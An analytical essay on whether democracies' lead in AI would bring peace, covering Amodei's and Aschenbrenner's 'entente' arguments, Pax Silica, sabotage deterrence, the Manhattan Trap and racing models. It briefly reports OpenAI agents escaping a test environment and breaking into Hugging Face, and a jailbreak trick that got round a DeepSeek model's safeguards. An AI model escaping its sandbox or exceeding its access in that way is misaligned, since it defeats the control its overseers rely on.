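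In October 2024 Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Corr (2025) quotes the plan at length and supports it in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits as the carrot. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The coalition would isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off giving up the competition than trying to "fight a superior foe". Amodei wrote that AI would not favour democracy or peace by itself. He claimed only that success "could optimistically lead" to an "eternal 1991", in a passage that Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*.

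Amodei wrote more about the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. In May his company, Anthropic, published *2028*, a paper describing two scenarios for that year. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and this "overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression". In the other, China is only a few months behind and uses AI to strengthen its army and its hackers. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described the alliance as a coalition open to any country that met the standards, and wrote that ideally the whole world would join.

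In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asked the industry to slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he wanted to give companies time to improve their safeguards and outside evaluators time to check them, rather than halt training. He proposed evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally global coordination. But he thought democracies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed.

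| Date and writer | Lead wanted | What rivals would get |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024, Aschenbrenner | About two years | Non-interference and the peaceful benefits of AI, if they accept limits on weapons and safety rules |
| October 2024, Amodei | "Robust military superiority" | The benefits of AI, if they stop competing with democracies |
| May 2026, Anthropic | 12 to 24 months | Talks on AI safety, in which Washington has more leverage |
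| June 2026, Amodei | No figure | Membership of the coalition, if they meet its standards |
| September 2026, Amodei | "As large as possible" | Eventual global coordination on the pace of AI |

The argument depends on four premises:

1. The country with the best AI will dominate militarily.
2. Democracies can keep a lead once they have one.
3. Democracies will use their lead well.
4. Rivals who fall behind will accept terms instead of attacking.

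### Would the best AI win wars?

Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

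This conclusion depends on how much AI speeds up military research. Aschenbrenner expects a century of progress in less than a decade. If research runs ten times as fast as usual, a two-year lead equals 20 years of normal progress, which is close to the technological gap in the Gulf War. At three times the usual speed, the same lead equals only six years. He describes what a tenfold speed-up would look like but gives no measurement showing that it will happen, and he admits that unknown limits and frictions could slow progress.

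The Gulf War also shows only what better technology can do to an army in open desert after more than five weeks of bombing. The United States had an even larger technological lead when it invaded Iraq in 2003. It beat the army in weeks but then fought insurgents for years. Aschenbrenner would probably answer that robot soldiers and police could both conquer a country and hold it.

Amodei has become more confident about this premise. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk (*Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*) that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for very powerful AI, "probably also has implications for intelligence and national defense". By June 2026 he thought AI was likely to be the dominant source of any nation's military and economic power. He wrote that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

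Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, thinks this skips too many steps. In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but points out that one country can have the best model while another leads in robotics or uses AI in more of its factories. Armed drones also need minerals, components, energy, trained engineers and a way to reach the battlefield. He therefore wants anyone who talks about a "lead" to name the capability and say whether it attacks or defends, whether it works outside a benchmark, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will outlast the next model release.

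Anthropic had answered some of this four months earlier. It divides the competition into model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and each country's political stability during the economic changes AI brings. It considers intelligence the most important but says China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting AI faster.

Anthropic's best example of a specific capability is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. The company gave selected partners access in April 2026. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

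This is a good answer for cyberattacks, but the evidence on other weapons is weaker. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also says that a government could deploy new capabilities such as autonomous targeting "in weeks, not years". This may be true of software, but new aircraft take longer to build, and Aschenbrenner himself thinks China is better at building things. He notes that in ten years China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

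Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle for this premise. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, by finding its submarines, sending in tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for each missile. Amodei lists similar possibilities and concedes that they may not be feasible, but says the stakes are too high to rely on nuclear deterrence. His argument is a reason for democracies to take precautions, but it isn't evidence that a lead would give them dominance. If the fear of nuclear retaliation has helped to keep the great powers at peace since 1945, an AI that removed the fear would also remove that protection, and peace would then depend on the restraint of whoever owned the AI.

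### How long could a lead last?

AI companies train and run their models on specialised chips, and China is short of them. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, a leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. According to *China's AI runs on American chips*, an article by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit group that worries about the risks of AI, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. But the article puts the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind.

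Anthropic blames the small gap on smuggled chips, on data centres in Southeast Asia that Chinese companies can use remotely, and on distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the American companies closely. Besides distilling American models, Chinese companies copy methods that Americans have already proved, train on the same specialised data more cheaply and read American researchers' blog posts. Spies can also steal unpublished work. No law can stop all of this, and even if one did, the estimated lead would be at the bottom of the range that Anthropic wants. A two-year lead would require a worse shortage of computing power in China, or something else that slowed China down.

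Some developers expect that once AI systems do most of the research on better AI, a country that is slightly ahead will improve faster and widen its lead. Amadori and colleagues call this part of the "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. Andrea Miotti, a co-author, runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence. Amodei calls a runaway advantage a risk and says only that the leader "may be able to increase their lead".

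Theft could end such a lead quickly, as Soviet spying helped end the American atomic monopoly. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily steal their key methods, or even a finished system.

Anthropic is also ambivalent about what a lead would achieve. It hopes to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it dislikes the word "race" because the term "can give the false impression that there is a finish line". It expects the contest to continue. If so, democracies would have to keep defending their lead, and the "eternal 1991" could never be secure.

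In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. She thinks anxiety about China will keep justifying acceleration, because people overreact to whatever Chinese advantage they notice, such as cheap electricity, even when measured capabilities show China behind.

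A lead of a few months could still be useful without giving anyone dominance. If Americans have a tool like Mythos Preview half a year before China does, they can use that time to repair their software. The argument for such a lead is much better than the argument for deterrence by overwhelming superiority, because it doesn't depend on AI defeating nuclear weapons or on China giving in.

### Can democracies be trusted with it?

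In January 2026 Amodei ranked the actors he feared would use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of undemocratic countries that merely host large data centres. He compared AI-armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. Democratic governments normally need many people to carry out their orders, some of whom will refuse an illegal one, but AI could remove that need.

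Amodei therefore wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. In his June essay he proposed banning fully autonomous weapons inside the country and having courts and legislatures oversee those used abroad, perhaps by giving judges an off switch. He also wanted anyone facing government action to have access to AI as capable as the government's.

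These are ideas for future laws, but the race for the lead has already begun. In May, Anthropic urged policies that would restrict China's access to chips and American models and promote American AI abroad. None of them would limit what democratic governments may do with the technology.

Aschenbrenner also admits that superintelligence would let its owner crush dissent, and that anyone would find it hard "to resist the terrible temptation to use this power". He hopes the American constitution will preserve competition between different values, but he gives no reason to think the constitution would survive a government with an army of obedient machines.

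Amodei put AI companies next on his list, and called it "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say so. He argued that they control large data centres, know best how to use their models, and could in principle use their products to brainwash millions of users. They lack a state's legitimacy, though, and much of what they would have to do to seize power would be illegal. By June he was citing the East India Company as a business that had taken on the powers of a state, and saying that neither governments nor companies could safely be given full control of AI. He offered Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one possible check. Anthropic designed the trust itself, and he agreed that the industry needed stronger checks.

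The left-wing magazine Current Affairs accepts much of this warning but rejects the conclusion. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues that Amodei confuses authoritarian states with aggressive ones. China's government represses its own people, it argues, but that does not by itself make it dangerous to others. The magazine judges the danger to other countries by who attacks them, and thinks the United States has a far worse record, citing the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after 2001 and the seizure of Venezuela's president. It thinks giving such power to the current US government in particular is reckless, and wants the United States to work with China through the United Nations.

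Amodei's reasoning is a partial reply. He fears an AI-equipped dictatorship because it could combine permanent repression with conquest, so China's conduct when it was weaker than the United States is a poor guide to how it would act with such AI. The magazine also plays down evidence against China, which invaded Vietnam in 1979 and claims the right to take Taiwan by force.

The American record counts against the idea that a democracy with unmatched power will be peaceful. But if Monteiro is right that a sole superpower fights more because so little restrains it, China in the same position would probably fight more too, so his theory is a reason to avoid giving anyone that position.

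Amodei worries that a balance between several AI powers would split the world into autocratic spheres, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each too strong for the others to defeat and each able to repress its own people forever. He does not object that such a balance would lead to war. In his view, a peaceful world might still be a terrible one, which is a serious objection to choosing a balance for the sake of peace alone. This objection is weaker against a balance that includes democracies, because their citizens could still remove their governments.

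### Would China give in?

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer its deal once it is clear that America will win the AI race. He argues that China will then "know they won't win" and will have to negotiate. His precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, in which countries agreed not to build bombs in return for help with civilian nuclear power, and American military power backed the bargain.

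That precedent instead shows that two strong rivals can agree to restrict weaker states. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 together, when both had thousands of warheads, and it let them keep their weapons. The Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan, the nuclear settlement that the United States proposed while it had a monopoly on the weapons. Anthropic says that prospects for talks with China on AI safety are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", but it cites no negotiation in which such an advantage helped.

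Aschenbrenner himself explains in a footnote why China might not wait. Everyone will know that the leader may soon gain a permanent lead, so there will be "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters" before that happens. He also thinks there is a real chance the race will end during a world war.

Powell's condition for preventive war implies that an American lead is more likely to provoke Chinese sabotage than open war. Suppose China thinks it would have an even chance of winning a war against the United States now and no chance later. It would gain from attacking now only if the war destroyed less than a third of what the two sides are fighting over. A nuclear war would destroy far more, so open war would make no sense. But sabotage of data centres might destroy only 2 per cent. It would be worth doing to prevent a fall of little more than two percentage points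 in China's chance of winning, provided that it worked and did not lead to a larger war, as it could.

Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough. To China, he writes, an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window". *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on a forum for effective altruists, goes further, arguing that presenting AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner describes more likely.

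The developers reply that China will compete whatever they write. China announced its ambition to lead the world in AI in 2017, and it had put tens of billions of dollars into chips and AI before American export controls began. This answers critics who say the developers started the race, but it doesn't address whether they are making it worse.

China also has reason to distrust the offer. Aschenbrenner would guarantee "noninterference in their affairs", but Amodei, in his January essay, wants to help democracies use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Corr presents the offer as the first step in a plan that would then use AI to defeat Chinese censorship and help citizens demand democracy. Many people would welcome that result, but the Communist Party's leaders would give up their best defence in return for a promise they could not enforce, and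 some supporters of the plan already hope to see them lose power. Amodei's June version partly addresses this, since members would keep full authority over their own affairs. They would still have to give up AI-powered repression, though, and he thinks China's government has the clearest path of any to a totalitarian state built on it.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

All four premises assume that the winner can control what it builds. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, challenged this assumption in *The Hopium Wars*, an essay published within days of *Machines of Loving Grace*. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He argued that researchers were much closer to building AI that surpasses humans than to knowing how to control it, so both sides would lose if either one finished. He called this a suicide race to distinguish it from an arms race, in which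 the winner ends up better off than the loser.

Tegmark proposed that each government set safety standards for its own companies, as governments already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could keep building what he calls tool AI, systems that people can control and use for particular purposes. He thought neither government would have to trust the other, because the United States and China each had its own reasons to stop its companies from building AI that might escape.

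His proposal works if both governments think the danger of losing control is large. Suppose a government values its own dominance at 100, a world where nobody builds superintelligence at 50, and losing control at −100. It will prefer that nobody builds if it puts the chance of losing control above one in four. A government that puts the chance at one in ten will want to build. Its rival may then join the race even if the rival thinks the danger is much greater, because it would face that danger anyway.

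Aschenbrenner uses similar reasoning to call a treaty "fanciful". Arms control worked in the 1980s, he says, because each side kept thousands of warheads and could gain little by cheating, whereas a secret AI programme that got a few months ahead might gain a decisive advantage. He agrees with Tegmark that a close race would be terrible for safety, but thinks the remedy is a lead, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to make its systems safe and still be ahead. Anthropic adds that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

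Each side's attempt to build a safe lead speeds up the other. By September 2026 Amodei had moved closer to Tegmark's position and was calling for the whole industry to slow down. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, one of his reasons was the break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environment. While calling for this slowdown, Amodei also wrote that Chinese projects would run risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". The break-in makes that contrast hard to accept. Bauschard notices a related contradiction, that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but treats it as an obedient tool of governments when he discusses China.

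ChinaTalk gives Amodei's new position some support by arguing that a slowdown in the United States would also slow Chinese companies, because they depend on following American ones. If American companies held back each model for six more months, Chinese companies would get new models to learn from about six months later, and the gap might hardly change. In that case, democracies could slow down by more than their lead, and fear of China would be a weaker reason to hurry than Amodei thinks.

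### What the developers gain

Almost everyone who makes this argument would profit if governments accepted it. Export controls deny chips to Anthropic's and OpenAI's Chinese competitors and may leave more for American buyers. Rules against distillation would protect the companies' most valuable products from cheap imitation, and a government campaign to export American AI would bring them customers. Altman asked for infrastructure that OpenAI needs. Aschenbrenner founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University. The fund gains if investors share his view of how much AI will matter.

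In January 2026 The Decoder reported accusations that Anthropic was stoking fear to limit competition. Other critics pointed to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with the data company Palantir. Some people read *We Must Pace the Frontier* as marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Alberto mentions this reading but takes Amodei's worries at face value.

A developer's financial interest in an argument does not refute it, because companies can profit from true claims as easily as from false ones. Some of Amodei's proposals would also cost Anthropic money. He wants the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, including Anthropic's, although large companies can afford strict testing more easily than small ones. Still, the financial interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who would not gain. 80,000 Hours, which sells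 neither chips nor models, provides such evidence on the chip gap. There is little evidence from anyone that an overwhelming lead would deter China or make it negotiate.

Some of the evidence for export controls comes from people who want them lifted. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that supplying the restricted American chips to China would have a "huge, really huge" effect. He has an interest too, since his company would like to buy the chips.

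## Washington's pursuit of AI dominance and the responses of rivals

The developers present an American lead in AI as protection for democracy. The American government also wants the lead, but talks mostly about winning. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, and in the foreword President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a matter of national security. The plan proposed removing regulations that slow AI companies, speeding up permits for data centres and selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. It also called for allies to copy American export controls, and suggested trade penalties for those that sold China what American firms could not. *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance* (Scott, 2025) reports that two weeks later Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Asian ministers that "American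 AI is open for business".

That November Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission. It instructed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers with the government's scientific data, and to train AI models for research on subjects such as fusion, semiconductors and critical minerals. These aims are mostly civilian, and the order did not set out to build superintelligence. But it described a race for "global technology dominance" and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, which gave the United States the first atomic bomb.

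On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", in a post reprinted in *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026) on the conservative website Townhall. Wolfers's worry about relying on a hegemon that is peace-loving "at the time" also applies to relying on a president.

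Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, had been more specific in March. National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy* reports him saying that the nation leading in AI would become the pre-eminent military power. Neither man explained how this would bring peace. Presumably nobody would dare to fight the winner, as Organski argued, but Wright's claim also gives any rival who believes it a strong reason to stop the United States from winning.

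### Pax Silica

The State Department named its main programme for AI supply chains Pax Silica. According to a Yonhap report relayed by Azernews, the department explains *pax* as peace, stability and long-term prosperity, and silica as the compound that manufacturers refine into silicon for chips. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* describes the programme as economic statecraft that "produces peace and security for America and its allies" through private investment and free enterprise. This is closest to hegemonic stability theory, in which the leading state supplies something that every state can use, except that Pax Silica reserves its benefits for partners.

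The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the founding declaration in December 2025. The word "peace" does not appear in it. In the copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the signatories do the following:

- They "encourage" joint projects along the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models.
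- They "intend" to cooperate on investment security and on what they call non-market practices, such as dumping goods below cost.
- They recognise the importance of cooperating when each enforces its own rules on sensitive technology.
- They will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties and creates no body to settle disputes. NE Global printed a harsher version, in which the signatories recall Trump's call for American leadership, want to reduce "coercive dependencies" and promise to build only networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". The Japanese copy has "excessive dependencies" instead and leaves out Trump and the countries of concern. A later Pax Silica declaration repeats the milder phrase, so members probably agreed on the Japanese copy's wording. A government that trades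 heavily with China could sign that more easily.

Pax Silica's membership grew quickly. ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, counts 25 signatories by August 2026 in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). In June, Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine newcomers, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), which summarizes the State Department's list, gives ten. The European Union was among them. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has endorsed the principles in a separate statement but is not a formal signatory, according to Startmag.

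Also in June, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which MLex reports commits them to policies that favour growth over strict regulation. Membership therefore brings some pressure to regulate AI as Washington does. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, argues that the "digital sovereignty" some countries want would lead to "synchronized mediocrity".

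In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft letter from the State Department to those 35 countries. The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* carries the report, which describes Pax Silica as non-binding. In the draft, however, a signature was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and could not be combined with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official said that countries couldn't "have it both ways". The draft was undated, Reuters could not find out whether or when officials would send it, and the State Department would not comment. In 1637 the Manchus made Korea choose between two claimants to the top of the tributary order by invading it. Washington was threatening only to exclude countries from Pax Silica, but its demand for a single allegiance was similar.

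On 15 November 2026 the seven founders, with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the text. The ten agree to treat two things as a shared responsibility. One is technology whose theft or transfer would give "hostile actors" a military advantage or undue economic leverage. The other is infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, such as ports, power supplies and communications networks. They also resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, on subjects from supply chains to security. (In the declaration AI is "super intelligence", the name Trump ordered his government to use in September, and a footnote explains that some signatories still mean artificial intelligence.)

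The San Francisco Declaration does not mention China or peace. On the same day, though, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026), a report for The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to China's government. The rule closes one of the routes Anthropic had complained about.

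### What partners can count on

In June 2026 an American order cut foreign users off from Anthropic's models. The order tested the Pax Silica Declaration's promise of access, which gave partners little recourse because the signatories had agreed only to "endeavor" to provide it. Such an order can have good security reasons, because models that find and exploit software flaws are dangerous in the wrong hands. But those reasons grow stronger as models improve, so partners have to expect access to be least certain for the most valuable systems.

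Crowe thought other countries tolerated British naval supremacy because Britain kept its markets open to them and protected their independence. By that reasoning, cutting off partners weakens a dominant power's position, because it gives them a reason to want another supplier. Some were already looking for one before the order. Scott wrote in August 2025 that the European Union had announced billions of euros for its own AI industry, and that Japan and Australia had plans to support local companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that some people in India described Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could control chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain.

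China may be no more reliable an AI supplier than the United States, so a country that switches could still be cut off. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models, and China has already used its near-monopolies in critical minerals to retaliate against American tariffs.

### China's organisation and the countries in between

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan. Xi Jinping launched the organization a year later and promoted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. No foreign government can switch off a model that a country has already downloaded, so the June order made China's offer more attractive. A country using one of these models would still depend on China for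 better versions.

Kazakhstan is the only state known to have joined both groups. It has large mineral reserves, a long border with China and little reason to offend either side. It signed the American declaration in June at the US Institute of Peace, which the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls the "Donald Trump World Peace Institute". According to The Times of Central Asia, it already produces copper, titanium, zinc and other metals that advanced industries use. A planned plant would add 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in chips, and the United States is supporting a tungsten project, but neither is a current source of supply.

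Tseng reports that Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, answered the San Francisco Declaration by calling AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objecting to "exclusive groupings". China would gain from open access to American chips, so its position is hardly neutral. The State Department had said at the launch that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any one country, according to *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) by VOA, the American state broadcaster. The draft letter is hard to reconcile with that statement.

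The two governments are also talking. In August, according to Townhall, every G20 country, including China and Russia, accepted non-binding principles that favour light regulation of AI. In September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of serious AI incidents. The mechanism was still not working in mid-November, VOA reports, and senior officials were mostly relying on direct contact. Bessent said further talks would cover warnings about safety problems and ways of testing advanced systems. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year.

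Anthropic expected such talks to go best when the American lead was large, but these began when the best Chinese models were only about half a year behind. The talks are modest, but they show that a government can be willing to discuss accidents without being far behind.

### Sabotage as deterrence

An incident hotline would help with accidents but would not make it safe for either side to lose the race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state trying to get superintelligence first should therefore expect sabotage. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety and has advised Elon Musk's company xAI. Schmidt, a former head of Google, invests in AI and military technology. Wang ran Scale AI, which sold services to AI companies and the Pentagon, and later took charge of AI development at Meta. Their argument runs as follows:

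1. A state that built and controlled superintelligence could put every rival at its mercy.
2. A state that built it and lost control could endanger everyone.
3. Rivals would be in danger either way, so they have reason to stop the project before it succeeds or fails.
4. They have the means. They can spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply by computer, or in the last resort bomb its data centres.
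5. Each state can foresee this and will hold back.

They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they want states to clarify how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and allow enough openness for rivals to tell an ordinary AI project from a bid for dominance. This is a balance-of-power theory, in which peace depends on each power remaining vulnerable, whereas peace through dominance requires one power to become safe from all the others.

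Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but the approach of superintelligence might be hard to see, especially if it came from better algorithms in ordinary data centres. Sabotage might also fail, because it has to succeed every time. If each attempt works four times in five, the chance of stopping five projects in a row is about one in three.

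The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and installed many more, and the United States and Israel eventually turned to bombing. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but bombing data centres in the United States or China would risk a nuclear war. The threat to bomb them, which is the last and most reliable step in the argument, is therefore also the hardest to believe. A threat of covert sabotage is easier to believe, but sabotage may only delay the project.

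These weaknesses make sabotage a poor guarantee of peace, but they don't make a bid for dominance safe. A government that thought losing would be intolerable could try sabotage even if it had little chance of working. Statements like Wright's support the first step of the argument by encouraging rivals to believe that the leader in AI will dominate militarily.

### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) aim their argument at people who want the United States to race. In *The Manhattan Trap* they make two assumptions that such people usually share. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states act rationally and understand this. They conclude that the same assumptions make racing self-defeating, for three reasons:

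- Rivals who expect a decisive advantage to fall to someone else may start a war to prevent it.
- Haste makes it more likely that the developers will lose control of what they build.
- If the winner does keep control, it holds enough power to destroy the checks on which democracy depends, at home as well as abroad.

Risks that a government might accept one at a time can together be enough to stop it racing. The government in the earlier example values its own dominance at 100, a world without superintelligence at 50 and disaster at −100, and it races despite a one in ten chance of losing control. Suppose it also sees a one in ten chance of war and a one in ten chance that victory would end its own democracy. Its chance of avoiding all three is then about 73 per cent, so racing is worth about 46 and it would rather nobody built superintelligence. If it puts each risk at only one in twenty,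 racing is worth about 71 and it races. A ruler who doesn't mind losing democracy will also leave out the third risk.

Katzke and Futerman describe the resulting situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side most wants both to hold back and races only for fear that the other will. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The table gives one government's values, using the 46 from above and two assumed figures for the cases where the rival races.

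| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The government holds back | 50 | −60 |
| The government races | 46 | −20 |

This government will hold back only if it is more than about 91 per cent sure that its rival will too, so agreeing that a race is bad is not enough to prevent one. If inspectors could detect cheating early enough for the government to catch up, it would lose 25 instead of 60 by holding back while its rival raced, and would need to be only about 56 per cent sure of its rival's restraint. A moratorium can therefore be in a government's interest without much trust, provided that it would discover cheating in time.

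*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of how they trained each model, and inspectors would check the snapshots against those records. A leading state could allow such checks on its own data centres first, to show that it was not seeking dominance. But the information that reassured a rival could also help that rival sabotage the data centres. Baruch and Gromyko had the same difficulty over who should open up first.

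The Manhattan Trap relies on its first assumption, that the best AI would win wars by itself. Bauschard and others doubt this, and if they are right, a rival has less reason to attack the leader. But the leader would also gain less, which removes much of Washington's case for hurrying. Supporters of a race could still argue that the advantage would be decisive and that rivals would not realise it until too late, but Trump and Wright have made that hard to argue by announcing the advantage in public.

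### Whether a larger lead is safer

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic still prefer a large, early lead, which would give the leader time to be careful. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, partly supports them. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of care from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The less careful the winner was, the more likely its system is to cause a disaster.

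The model also includes enmity, which is how much each team minds another team winning safely. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at 1, it considers that victory as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's care equals its lead divided by the enmity, because if the leader took any more care, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader's care is only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If its lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely careful.

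Reducing enmity lowers the risk, as increasing the lead does. With the lead still at 0.2 but enmity at 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. If a government then widens its lead to 0.3 by cutting its rival off from chips, and the rival's resentment raises enmity to 0.8, the leader can maintain a care level of only 0.375. The chance of disaster rises to 62.5 per cent, even though the lead is 50 per cent larger. Whether American policy has this effect depends on how much each new restriction slows China and how much it hardens Chinese attitudes, and nobody has measured the second.

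Armstrong and his colleagues also found that danger can increase when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. Inspections that reveal who is ahead could therefore lead rivals in a close race to take more risks, unless both sides have already agreed to stop.

Their model leaves out attacks, so it does not test whether a rival would let the leader widen its lead in peace. The developers' argument specifies an early lead to deal with this problem, because a lead that nobody fears yet gives nobody a reason to attack. Such a lead was easier to imagine before the American and Chinese governments both announced that they meant to lead in AI. The best Chinese models are only months behind, so the United States would now have to open up a large lead in full view of a nuclear-armed rival, partly by restricting that rival's supply of chips.

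## How often the claim was borne out, and what its users had in common

Nobody has yet held the kind of lead in AI that Washington and the developers want, so any evidence that it would bring peace has to come from earlier cases of supremacy. The table compares these cases by who was at peace, what burdens dominance imposed, what else could explain the peace, and how it ended.

| Case | Dominance achieved? | Who was at peace | Main costs | Other explanations | How it ended |
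|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 30 BC to AD 235 | Yes, around the Mediterranean | Most provinces, apart from revolts and civil wars | Conquest, mass enslavement, taxes for the army | Few, since Rome had absorbed its rivals | Fifty years of civil war and invasion |
| China, 1368 to 1841 | Yes, in East Asia | China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan, apart from two to six wars | Steppe wars, the occupation of Vietnam, the killing of the Dzungars | Distance, China's limited demands, its neighbours' own strength | Defeat by Britain, then by France and Japan |
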